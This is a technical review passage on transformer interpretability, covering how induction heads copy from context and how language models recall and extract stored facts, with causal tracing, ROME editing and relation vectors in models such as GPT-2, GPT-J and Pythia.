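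| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They produce some of the gain | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The argument for large models rests partly on continuity. Small and large models go through the same transition, with similar gains before and after it, so the simplest assumption is that they share a mechanism. But larger models have room for more kinds of composition. If those form at the same time as induction heads, they could account for much of the gain without changing the curves.

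Saldaña Ulloa tested the role of MLP layers on an artificial copying task. Deleting the strongest induction head reduced copying significantly more than deleting random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. But deleting the MLP in the same layer had a comparable or larger effect. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

The result shows that copying in an ordinary transformer depends on more than the two heads in the textbook algorithm. It does not show that the MLP performs the match or the copy, because an entire MLP layer is much larger than one head, and deleting it may disrupt almost everything that later layers do.

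In the GPT-2 family, deleting the strongest induction head had a weak or insignificant effect, probably because other heads can do the same job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) grouped the heads of GPT-2 small by the connections in their weights, and one group of thirty contained most of the induction machinery. The paper then measured how much better the model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears. Fixing the outputs of the five recognised induction heads at their averages removed 60.8% of this improvement. Doing the same to all thirty heads removed 94.7%, while random sets of thirty from the same layers typically removed about 2%. Most of the additional heads had almost no effect individually, so an experiment that removes one head at a time would have missed them.

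### Copying concepts

Induction heads would explain more of in-context learning if they could also match text that is similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that appeared to do this. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word, even though the word order differed.

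Another head worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly across the four equally common categories. Both heads also passed the test on random tokens. The translation head scored high on prefix matching (0.85) but only 0.20 on copying, perhaps because later layers have to process its output before it becomes a prediction.

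The mechanism allows for this kind of generalisation because, if earlier layers give "dog" and "chien" similar vectors, a query for one will match a key for the other. But Olsson and colleagues could not trace the circuits in a model that large, and a few examples cannot show how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found two kinds of induction head. Token-level induction heads copy one token at a time and are vital for copying nonsense. Concept-level induction heads copy whole words or other lexical units, and are responsible for many tasks that depend on meaning, such as translating single words. During training, these heads learn to attend to the last token of a word that spans several tokens.

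When Feucht and colleagues ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. This is difficult to explain if the same heads copy both exact wording and meaning, so the two kinds of copying seem to be largely independent. The standard prefix-matching test uses random tokens, which contain no meaningful words, so a high score is a poor guide to which heads copy concepts.

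### Induction as smoothed counting

The simple algorithm copies whatever followed the last match, which can be a poor prediction if the phrase has occurred only once or has had several continuations. Older language models counted n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens, and dealt with this problem by smoothing the counts. They combined evidence from long matches, which are specific but rare, with evidence from shorter ones, and reserved some probability for continuations that had not occurred.

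D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that an induction circuit can do both. Their construction has two attention layers. In the first, k heads copy the previous k tokens into each position. In the second, a single head compares the k most recent tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position. Every agreement adds to the attention score, by an amount βᵣ for the token r places back. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the circuit predicts token m with probability

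P(m) = (e^κ / V + Σ e^(β_M) N_M(m)) / (e^κ + Σ e^(β_M) N_M)

M is a set of places where the two contexts agree, and β_M is the sum of the βᵣ for those places. N_M is the number of earlier positions with exactly that pattern of agreement, and N_M(m) is the number of those that hold token m. V is the vocabulary size. The terms with κ come from a special token at the start of the text, which acts as a small amount of evidence for every possible continuation.

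For example, suppose k = 2, the vocabulary has five tokens, and the text is "E B D B D B D B D A B C A B". The full context "A B" occurred once before and was followed by C, but four other occurrences of B were followed by D. Seven earlier positions match neither token of the context. If both β values are 2, the full match gets a weight of e⁴ ≈ 54.6, each partial match gets e² ≈ 7.4, and each of the other positions gets 1.

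| Method | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count what followed "A B" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Count what followed "B" | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Circuit, β = 5 | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Circuit, β = 2 | 2% | 5% | 60% | 32% | 0% |
| Circuit, β = 2, with start token (e^κ = 5) | 3% | 6% | 58% | 32% | 1% |

Large values of β reproduce strict counting of full matches. Smaller values let the many partial matches count as well, and the start token gives E some probability even though E never followed anything in the text.

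The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. To see what training produces, D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers, including standard ones, on artificial sequences in which each token depended on the previous k tokens. The models relied on partial matches when there was no start token, but with a start token they added pseudo-counts and matched the best possible predictor when different contexts had unrelated continuations. When contexts with the same recent tokens had similar continuations, the models combined partial matches with pseudo-counts. These experiments don't establish whether induction heads in large language models balance the two methods in the same way, because natural text has no fixed k and those models have many other components.

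### Models that copy or reuse their layers

Most of the evidence above comes from transformers trained as a fixed stack of separate layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) compares such a model with a grown model and a looped one. All three apply 36 layers to each token and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The standard model has 3 billion parameters. The grown model starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates four from the middle, and the copies are then trained independently. The looped model runs one block of eight layers twice.

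Growing the model by duplicating layers also copied its early induction heads. The twelve heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the final grown model descended from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the twelve came from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication. Strong heads appeared every four layers in the grown model. In the looped model, they appeared in both passes through the shared block. The standard model showed no comparable pattern.

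The grown and looped models also gained more from context, though this does not always mean better predictions. Both were worse than the standard model on early tokens. The grown model overtook it after about 1,000 tokens, but the looped model, which has fewer separate parameters, was still behind at the end of the text. Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference between early and late loss, can therefore be larger partly because a model starts out worse.

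Kapl and colleagues then removed up to 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average. Removing many induction heads reduced the in-context gain and few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. In all three models, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, than on induction heads. On ordinary text, the damage from removing induction heads grew with the length of the preceding context, while the damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off. Late in the text, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the standard model.

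## Factual recall: enriching the subject and extracting the attribute

An induction head can only copy what the prompt contains. To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model must have stored the fact in its weights during training. Researchers divide such a fact into a subject (Beats Music), a relation (is owned by) and an attribute or object (Apple). The usual account of how a model retrieves the attribute comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023).

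### From "Beats Music" to "Apple" in three steps

In the first step, called subject enrichment, early MLP layers add information about the company to the vector at "Music", the last token of the subject. They add many attributes at once because the words "is owned by" come later, so the model cannot use them at that position. Next, information about the relation moves to the final position, "by". Finally, attention heads in the upper layers read the enriched vector at "Music" and write "Apple" at the final position.

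Geva and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. To find out when information reaches the final position, they stopped that position from attending to certain earlier tokens by setting the attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in only one layer could pass through the next.

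Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other earlier tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Part of the drop is unrelated to factual recall, because these models depend heavily on the first position of a text, whatever token is there. When the first position stayed available, the largest effect of blocking the subject was about 40%, but information about the relation still arrived in earlier layers than information about the subject.

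To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last subject token and counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "retired". The average embedding of the subject's tokens gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, so most of the information came from later components. Deleting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position reduced the share by about 88%, while deleting attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

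To study the last step, they looked for attention layers whose output at the final position had the model's eventual answer as its top token. GPT-2 XL had at least one such layer on 68.2% of prompts. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject reduced this to 30.2%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads were selecting it from many candidates. Some heads also seem to store facts themselves. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer, some head's OV matrix mapped one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer, as with "iPod" and "Apple".

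The account is incomplete even for these models. On almost a third of the prompts, no attention layer had the answer as its top token. An MLP layer had the answer as its top token on 31.3% of the prompts, sometimes when an attention layer did too.

The steps occur in the same order in newer models. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the vector at the final position from one prompt into another, using Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-2 models. For example, the vector might come from a prompt about the language of Japan and go into a prompt about the capital of France. When the vector was copied in the middle layers, the model usually answered "French", applying the new relation to the original country. This happened 79–86% of the time at the best layer for each model. When the vector was copied in late layers, the model answered "Japanese".

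The relation began to control the output before the country did. The gap was 10 to 16 layers if control means a success rate above 40%, and 4 to 10 layers if it means a rate above 50%. Replacing the vector at the country's own position in an early layer changed the answer 90–100% of the time. The information about the country is therefore available from the start but reaches the final position late. Agarwal used only short fill-in-the-blank prompts and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

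### MLP layers as key-value memories

The idea that MLP layers supply the attributes builds on an earlier interpretation of their two matrices. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) wrote the layer, without its bias terms, as

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the layer's input and f is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row kᵢ of K is a key, and the matching row vᵢ of V is its value. The layer takes the dot product of x with each key, applies f, and uses the results as weights to sum the values. With the example f above, if x has dot products of 3, −2 and 0.5 with three keys, the output is 3v₁ + 0.5v₃. A key and its value are the input and output weights of one neuron. The number of neurons is typically four times the dimension of the residual stream, according to *Transformer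 Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

For "Beats Music", one of the neurons contributing most in layer 20 of GPT-2 XL has a value vector that favours "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "software".

To see what keys respond to, the 2020 study sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students examined the 25 pieces of text that activated each key most strongly and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a text ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

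The evidence about values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's most favoured token matched the next token in its key's strongest example at most 3.5% of the time, though chance would give only 0.0004%. In the first ten layers, the agreement was close to zero, perhaps because their outputs aren't in the coordinates that the unembedding uses.

A single neuron rarely stores a complete fact. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, so the layer's output is usually a mixture of hundreds of values. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any individual value.

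### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the vectors that matter most to a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher saves all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer, "Seattle".
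3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but puts back the saved vector at one position and layer.

The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the third step for every position and layer shows where restoration helps. On a similar prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise reduced the answer's probability from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring one vector raised it to 40%, the indirect effect would be 39.9 percentage points.

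Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 points on average, and restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When they held the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values, restoring vectors in the lowest layers had little effect, which indicates that the early vectors matter mainly because later MLP layers use them.

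From these results, they hypothesised that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts at the last token of the subject, and that attention later copies the information to the final position. They also conjectured that any one of these layers could store any fact. To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a fact by editing one matrix in one MLP layer.

ROME treats the layer's second matrix W (the value matrix V above, transposed) as a memory that maps keys to values. A key is now the whole pattern of neuron activations at the last subject token, not the input weights of one neuron. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the method takes three steps. It averages this pattern over texts that end in "Space Needle" to obtain the key k\*. It then searches for an output v\* that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing what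 the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

This is small when k has little in common with k\*, so most other facts should survive.

After editing with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer on 99.8% of 10,000 test facts. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so this result alone is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Better evidence came from a harder test, in which the model edited with ROME also gave the new answer to rephrased prompts, without changing its answers about other subjects. The competing methods failed at one or the other.

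### Does tracing show where to edit?

If ROME works because it edits the place where a fact is stored, edits should work best where causal tracing finds the largest effect. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. ROME edits layer 6 of that model by default, but for many facts, the largest tracing effect was in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. The correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

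ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But the result was similar for other methods and tasks, including fine-tuning and erasing a fact, where success varied more. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. Its link with editing was strongest when the edit had to make the model produce the correct answer from a noisy subject, which is almost the same problem as in tracing.

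Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things, not that tracing is wrong. In their view, tracing shows where vectors carry information about a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the output. Tracing did correctly identify the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Still, the distinction weakens the original argument for localised storage, because a successful edit shows that a layer can be made to supply a fact, but not that it supplied the fact before the edit.

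It remains puzzling that a single layer can override information built up over many others. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. They admit that this would be surprising, since later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for a minimal set of layers that the subject's vectors must pass through before the model can give the answer. For example, on the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they fed Merkel's vectors only through the chosen layers. In the layers between, they used vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. Layers 4 and 8 were enough to produce "German".

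For most facts, the set contained more than one layer and had gaps. When the search could continue into later layers, it usually found a longer, deeper alternative set. Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit succeeds by changing a step the computation needs, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. The alternative sets are backups that appear under intervention, so the model may not use them in a normal run.

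The type of component that contributes most to recall also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP layers are important in GPT-type models, but found that attention contributed more than the MLP layers in Qwen-type models. Recent studies still find that the last subject token is important, but the idea that facts are stored at a single site in the middle MLP layers now looks like a simplification based on a few older models.

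### Extracting an attribute with a linear function

Between the enriched subject and the answer lie many layers of nonlinear computation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations, one matrix and one offset reproduce most of its effect:

o = Ws + b

Here s is the vector at the last subject token in an intermediate layer, and o is the vector from which the model predicts the answer. W and b are the same for every subject but differ between relations.

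W comes from the model's own computation, without training a probe. If F is the function that takes s to o, then near a particular subject s₀

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

where W contains the derivatives of F, which record how a small change in each coordinate of s changes each coordinate of o. Multiplying out gives b = F(s₀) − Ws₀. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight examples of a relation. Because of layer normalisation, the resulting W underestimates how much o changes, so they multiplied it by a constant.

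They tested 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. For 48% of the relations, the linear function gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. It did much worse when s was the subject's embedding, which supports the idea that enrichment has to come first. Adding a fixed vector for each relation, without the matrix W, also did worse, although the next section describes tasks where addition is enough.

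The linear function failed badly on some relations. No linear method matched the model on more than 6% of subjects for "company CEO", even though GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The failures were worst when the answers were names of people or companies, possibly because there are too many such names for a single layer to encode linearly. Popovič and Färber report a related pattern in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), where the range of possible answers to a relation predicts how well a linear probe can identify that relation and how concentrated its features are in individual heads.

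To check that the model uses this linear structure, Hernandez and colleagues ran the function backwards. The change in s that should turn one answer o into another answer o′ is

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

For example, the edit should make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. It uses an approximate inverse of the linear function's matrix W, because an exact inverse amplifies noise in the weak directions of W. For several relations, the edit worked about as well as swapping in the vector of a subject that really has the target attribute, such as a real guitarist. Edits also tended to be more successful for relations with more accurate linear functions (correlation 0.84).

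The fit also depends on the layer. For the sport a person plays, it was good from layer 7 to layer 17 and then collapsed, but it did not collapse in prompts that listed names followed by sports. In late layers, the vector at a position may lose general information about the subject as it shifts to predicting the next token, which in those lists is the sport itself.

### Adding up partial evidence

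In the three-step account, the relation helps the heads pick the right attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that much of the selection happens through addition instead. They studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B, and identified four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and write facts about it, whatever the relation.
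- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do both.
- MLP layers at the final position raise the scores of many countries without favouring the correct one.

Some invented scores show how these contributions combine:

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
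| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Neither the subject heads nor the relation heads can single out Italy, but the sum of their outputs does. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, so 12 gives 0.5 and 8 gives −0.5.

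The heads were classified by dividing each head's effect on a token's score among the positions it attends to. In a subject head, the subject's tokens contributed on average more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens. Relation heads met the reverse condition. Subject heads were often active even when they weren't useful. For example, on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raised the score of "basketball". This helps explain why the model's top predictions include other facts about the subject, as well as wrong countries.

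The dataset was small and written by hand, and a prompt counted as correct if the answer was among the top ten tokens. The method also measures only direct contributions to the scores. Addition and selection can coexist, because the relation sometimes affects how strongly a subject head attends to the subject. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

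Chughtai and colleagues also offer a partial explanation of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Training on the first sentence strengthens enrichment at A and the heads that extract B from it, but this mechanism does not retrieve A from B. They describe their evidence for this explanation as indirect.

Sometimes the model seems to look up the fact after moving the subject. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that heads in GPT-2 small copy "France" itself to the final position, where a later MLP layer turns it into "Paris". Under the logit lens, "France" became visible at layer 9, and "Paris" overtook it at layer 10. One of the two main heads could also map countries directly to capitals, so it took part in both routes.

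Models also use parallel routes to recall facts that change over time, such as who held an office in a given year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found two routes in each of four open-weight models. In one, the date changes the vector at the last subject token, and heads then read the version of the fact for that year. In the other, the final position attends to the date directly, and MLP layers there favour the answer that fits the date. Most prompts use both routes, and their contributions are additive.

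### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

A prompt can also contradict what the model learned. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired each of 248 countries and territories with every wrong capital, which produced 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4B answered with the memorised city 43% of the time and with the city in the prompt 26% of the time.

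The training data for the Pythia models is public, which made it possible to count how often each name appeared in it. The models gave the memorised answer more often when the country was common in the data, and used the city in the prompt less often when that city was common. Larger models relied more on memory, up to the largest size tested, 2.8 billion parameters.

Yu and colleagues then measured how much each head directly favoured "Warsaw" over "London". In Pythia-1.4B, they selected a memory head in layer 15 and an in-context head in layer 19. Multiplying the memory head's value vectors by −0.7 raised the share of in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorised answers to 4%. Because the negative factor reverses the head's contribution, this result overstates the head's normal effect. Strengthening the memory head had a much smaller effect, raising memorised answers only to 50%,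 possibly because MLP layers also store part of the fact.

The memory head seems to supply geographical knowledge specifically. The directions it writes most strongly correspond to geographical words, and the same intervention failed on a dataset that included facts about products and people, where both memorised and in-context answers became less common. There is no evidence that the head acts as a general switch between memory and context.

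A subject's vector can still encode a stored fact when a misleading prompt leads the model to give a different answer. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, and similar prompts for thousands of other facts. The model's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. When they applied the linear function for the relation to the vector at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time.

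The effect of word frequency is less general than the early experiments suggested. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) repeated the comparison on a wider set of models and found that the effect differs between some of them. Post-training, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, made some model families rely more on memory and others less. Rewording the question or adding unrelated prose to the prompt could also substantially change how much a model relied on memory.

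## Applying a relation by adding a vector

A model can also bring the subject's name to the final position and then convert it into the answer there. Merullo et al. (2023) found signs of this on prompts about capital cities. The country first becomes the leading candidate for the next token, and then MLP layers add a vector that shifts the prediction to the capital. A vector from a prompt about Poland also shifts the prediction from "China" towards "Beijing", so it seems to represent the relation between a country and its capital rather than one particular fact.

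### From "Poland" to "Warsaw", layer by layer

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, with numbers from 0 to 23. Merullo and colleagues gave it a one-shot prompt with the capital of Somalia as the example and the capital of Poland as the question. They then applied the logit lens at the final position:

| Layer | Top token | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | Nonsense | |
| 14 | "St" | |
| 15–18 | "Poland" | Argument formation |
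| 19 | "Warsaw" | Function application |
| 20–23 | "Warsaw" | Saturation |

The names of the stages come from an analogy with a computer function, get_capital(x). The model prepares the argument x, applies the function, and then keeps the result.

To look for the same sequence across many prompts, they tracked the reciprocal rank of each word, which is 1 for the top token, 1/2 for the second and 1/10 for the tenth. On average, the country's curve rises and then falls while the capital's curve rises, so the two cross. Most of the models they tested, from GPT-2 small to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, showed this crossing on three tasks: naming capitals, capitalising a colour word, and putting a verb into the past tense. The curves crossed about two thirds of the way through each of these models, though somewhat later in the Poland example, in the twentieth of 24 layers.

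The pattern was clearer in deeper models, perhaps partly because of how it was measured. Lens readings were taken only after each MLP layer, so in a shallow model the argument can appear and disappear between two readings.

The saturation stage is less well supported than the other two, because the late layers keep changing the prediction after the answer has reached the top of the ranking. Lv and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the answer's probability can fall while the answer stays at the top, with or without examples in the prompt. In the last layer, most heads attend to the first position and add frequent tokens such as "and", while the MLP layer pushes the prediction towards an average of the vocabulary. Counteracting both effects raised the average probability of the correct capital from 5.5% to 25.9%.

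### Moving the vector to another country

The lens shows a switch at layer 19 but not whether the vector added there would work for another country. To test this, Merullo and colleagues saved the output of MLP layer 19 on the Poland prompt. They then gave the model a repeating string of unrelated words, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model normally continues the pattern with "China", and the string contains no cue to name a capital. When they replaced the output of every MLP layer from 18 to 23 with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top prediction.

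An invented example shows how a vector with no information about China can have this effect. Suppose coordinate x₁ of the residual stream stands for Poland and x₂ for China, while x₃ is negative for countries and positive for capitals. The unembedding scores "Poland" as x₁ − x₃, "Warsaw" as x₁ + x₃, "China" as x₂ − x₃ and "Beijing" as x₂ + x₃. The saved vector is o = (0, 0, 4).

| Vector at the final position | Poland | Warsaw | China | Beijing |
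|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland as argument: (3, 0, −2) | 5 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| The same plus o: (3, 0, 2) | 1 | 5 | −2 | 2 |
| China as argument: (0, 3, −2) | 2 | −2 | 5 | 1 |
| The same plus o: (0, 3, 2) | −2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| o alone: (0, 0, 4) | −4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |

On its own, o raises the scores of both capitals equally, and the country already in the stream determines which one scores higher. This resembles the MLP contributions that Chughtai and colleagues found, which raise the scores of many possible answers at once. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) uses a similar structure in a theoretical model, where each answer vector is the sum of a task-specific part, an answer-specific part, and noise.

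In the real model, the saved vectors raised the correct answer in all three tasks but often not to the top:

| Task | Answer became the top token | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 21.3% | 37% |
| Capitalising colour words | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

Adding the vector improved the typical rank of the correct capital from about 10th to 3rd for countries. It also improved the rank from about 17th to 4th for US states, even though the vector came from a prompt about a country. Rankings improved about as much for irregular verbs as for regular ones. These results are evidence that the vector applies a general relation, but the correct capital ranked first for only 21.3% of countries.

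When adding the vector failed, the country usually remained the top-ranked token. Sometimes the wrong city replaced it, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations between some less frequently mentioned countries and their capitals. The tokenizer caused other failures. It treats "purple" as one token but splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple", and "Pur" begins many other words, so there is less reason to expect a consistent direction from "purple" to "Pur".

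Intervening on six layers also makes the result harder to interpret. Adding the vector at any single layer from 18 onwards helped by about the same amount but did not make the answer the model's top prediction, so the model may make several similar updates in a row. However, the full intervention also removes whatever those six MLP layers would have added, and that removal alone could help the answer.

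An experiment on the original capitalisation task separates these two effects. The intact model scored 41%. Removing the MLP layers in the top third of the model reduced accuracy to 4.5%, and adding the capitalisation vector in their place raised it to 29.5%. Subtracting the vector instead reduced accuracy to 0%. The direction of the vector therefore matters here, and removing the layers does not explain the gain.

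Lv and colleagues found a related constant in the MLP layers of GPT-2 small. They approximated each layer's output as a weighted sum of the layer's input and its head outputs, plus an offset that was the same for every prompt. Adding the MLP output in layer 10 made the capital rank above the country, even though that output was almost perpendicular to the unembedding directions of both words and the logit lens on it alone gave both a probability of about zero. Within the plane that contains the two unembedding directions, the constant offset pointed close to the direction from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. In a late layer of GPT-2 large, the similarity was 0.821.

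These similarities are weaker evidence than they look, because projecting onto a plane discards almost all of the vector. A random direction in a plane would reach a similarity of 0.946 about one time in ten. The similarities support the idea of a shared shift, but we can learn little from them about what else the offset does.

### Answers from memory and answers in the prompt

Merullo and colleagues then removed MLP layers, starting from the top of the model, to see which tasks needed them. They compared tasks where the model has to produce a word that is not in the prompt with tasks where it only has to copy a word from the prompt.

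The closest comparison used two prompts that list coloured objects and differ by a single character. In one, the list contains "silver" but the worked example answers "Silver", so the model should convert "brown" to "Brown" in the next question. In the other, the example answers "silver", so the model can copy "brown".

Removing 24 MLP layers (39 billion parameters) from BLOOM lowered accuracy by 73 percentage points on the first version and apparently by 17 points on the second. The paper gives these drops as "73%" and "17%", but it also reports a final accuracy of 1% on the first version. A relative drop of 73% would mean that BLOOM started below 4%, while a drop of 73 points means that it started at about 74%.

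The other models showed the same contrast, for capitals as well as colours. When the prompt stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland before asking for the capital, "Warsaw" was already the top-ranked token at layer 16 of GPT-2 Medium, and the X-shaped crossing disappeared. Copying seems to depend much less on the late MLP layers, which fits the evidence that attention heads can copy tokens.

The experiment is weaker evidence about factual recall in particular. Capitalising a word requires knowledge of spelling but not of any fact about the world. The capital-cities task does test a fact, but its two versions also differ in difficulty because one contains the answer. Damage to the model might hurt the harder version more even if the late MLP layers had no special role in recall.

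### Word vectors and one-to-one relations

The comparison with word2vec refers to a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector, based on the words that appear near it. Differences between these vectors capture some relations, so that

v(Warsaw) − v(Poland) + v(China) ≈ v(Beijing)

The difference v(Warsaw) − v(Poland) serves the same purpose as the saved MLP output, but a researcher has to calculate it from a known pair of words. GPT-2 Medium produces the MLP output itself while answering a question. Function vectors, the subject of the next section, can also make a model name capitals, but they come from attention heads and do not work as offsets between words.

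Early results with word vectors were less impressive than they seemed. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) note that the calculated vector is often closest to one of the three input words, and that the expected answer then ranks first only because the test excludes those words. The GPT-2 intervention most often fails in a similar way, with "China" remaining the top prediction. Merullo and colleagues counted this as a failure, so their success rates come from a stricter test than the one used for word vectors.

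Both methods also work better for some relations than for others. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that, with word vectors, results were better for encyclopedic relations than for dictionary-type ones, and better for inflections such as verb tense than for the derivation of new words.

Relations in which several inputs share an answer are a particular problem for addition. Argentina and Spain should both lead to "Spanish", but adding the same vector to both leaves them exactly as far apart as before:

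(x₁ + o) − (x₂ + o) = x₁ − x₂

Both vectors could still end up closest to "Spanish", but the addition does not bring them closer together, whereas a matrix can, by shrinking the directions in which they differ. This may be one reason why Hernandez and colleagues needed a matrix as well as an offset to reproduce many relations. But they started from the subject's own vector, so their result does not directly test an addition at the final position.

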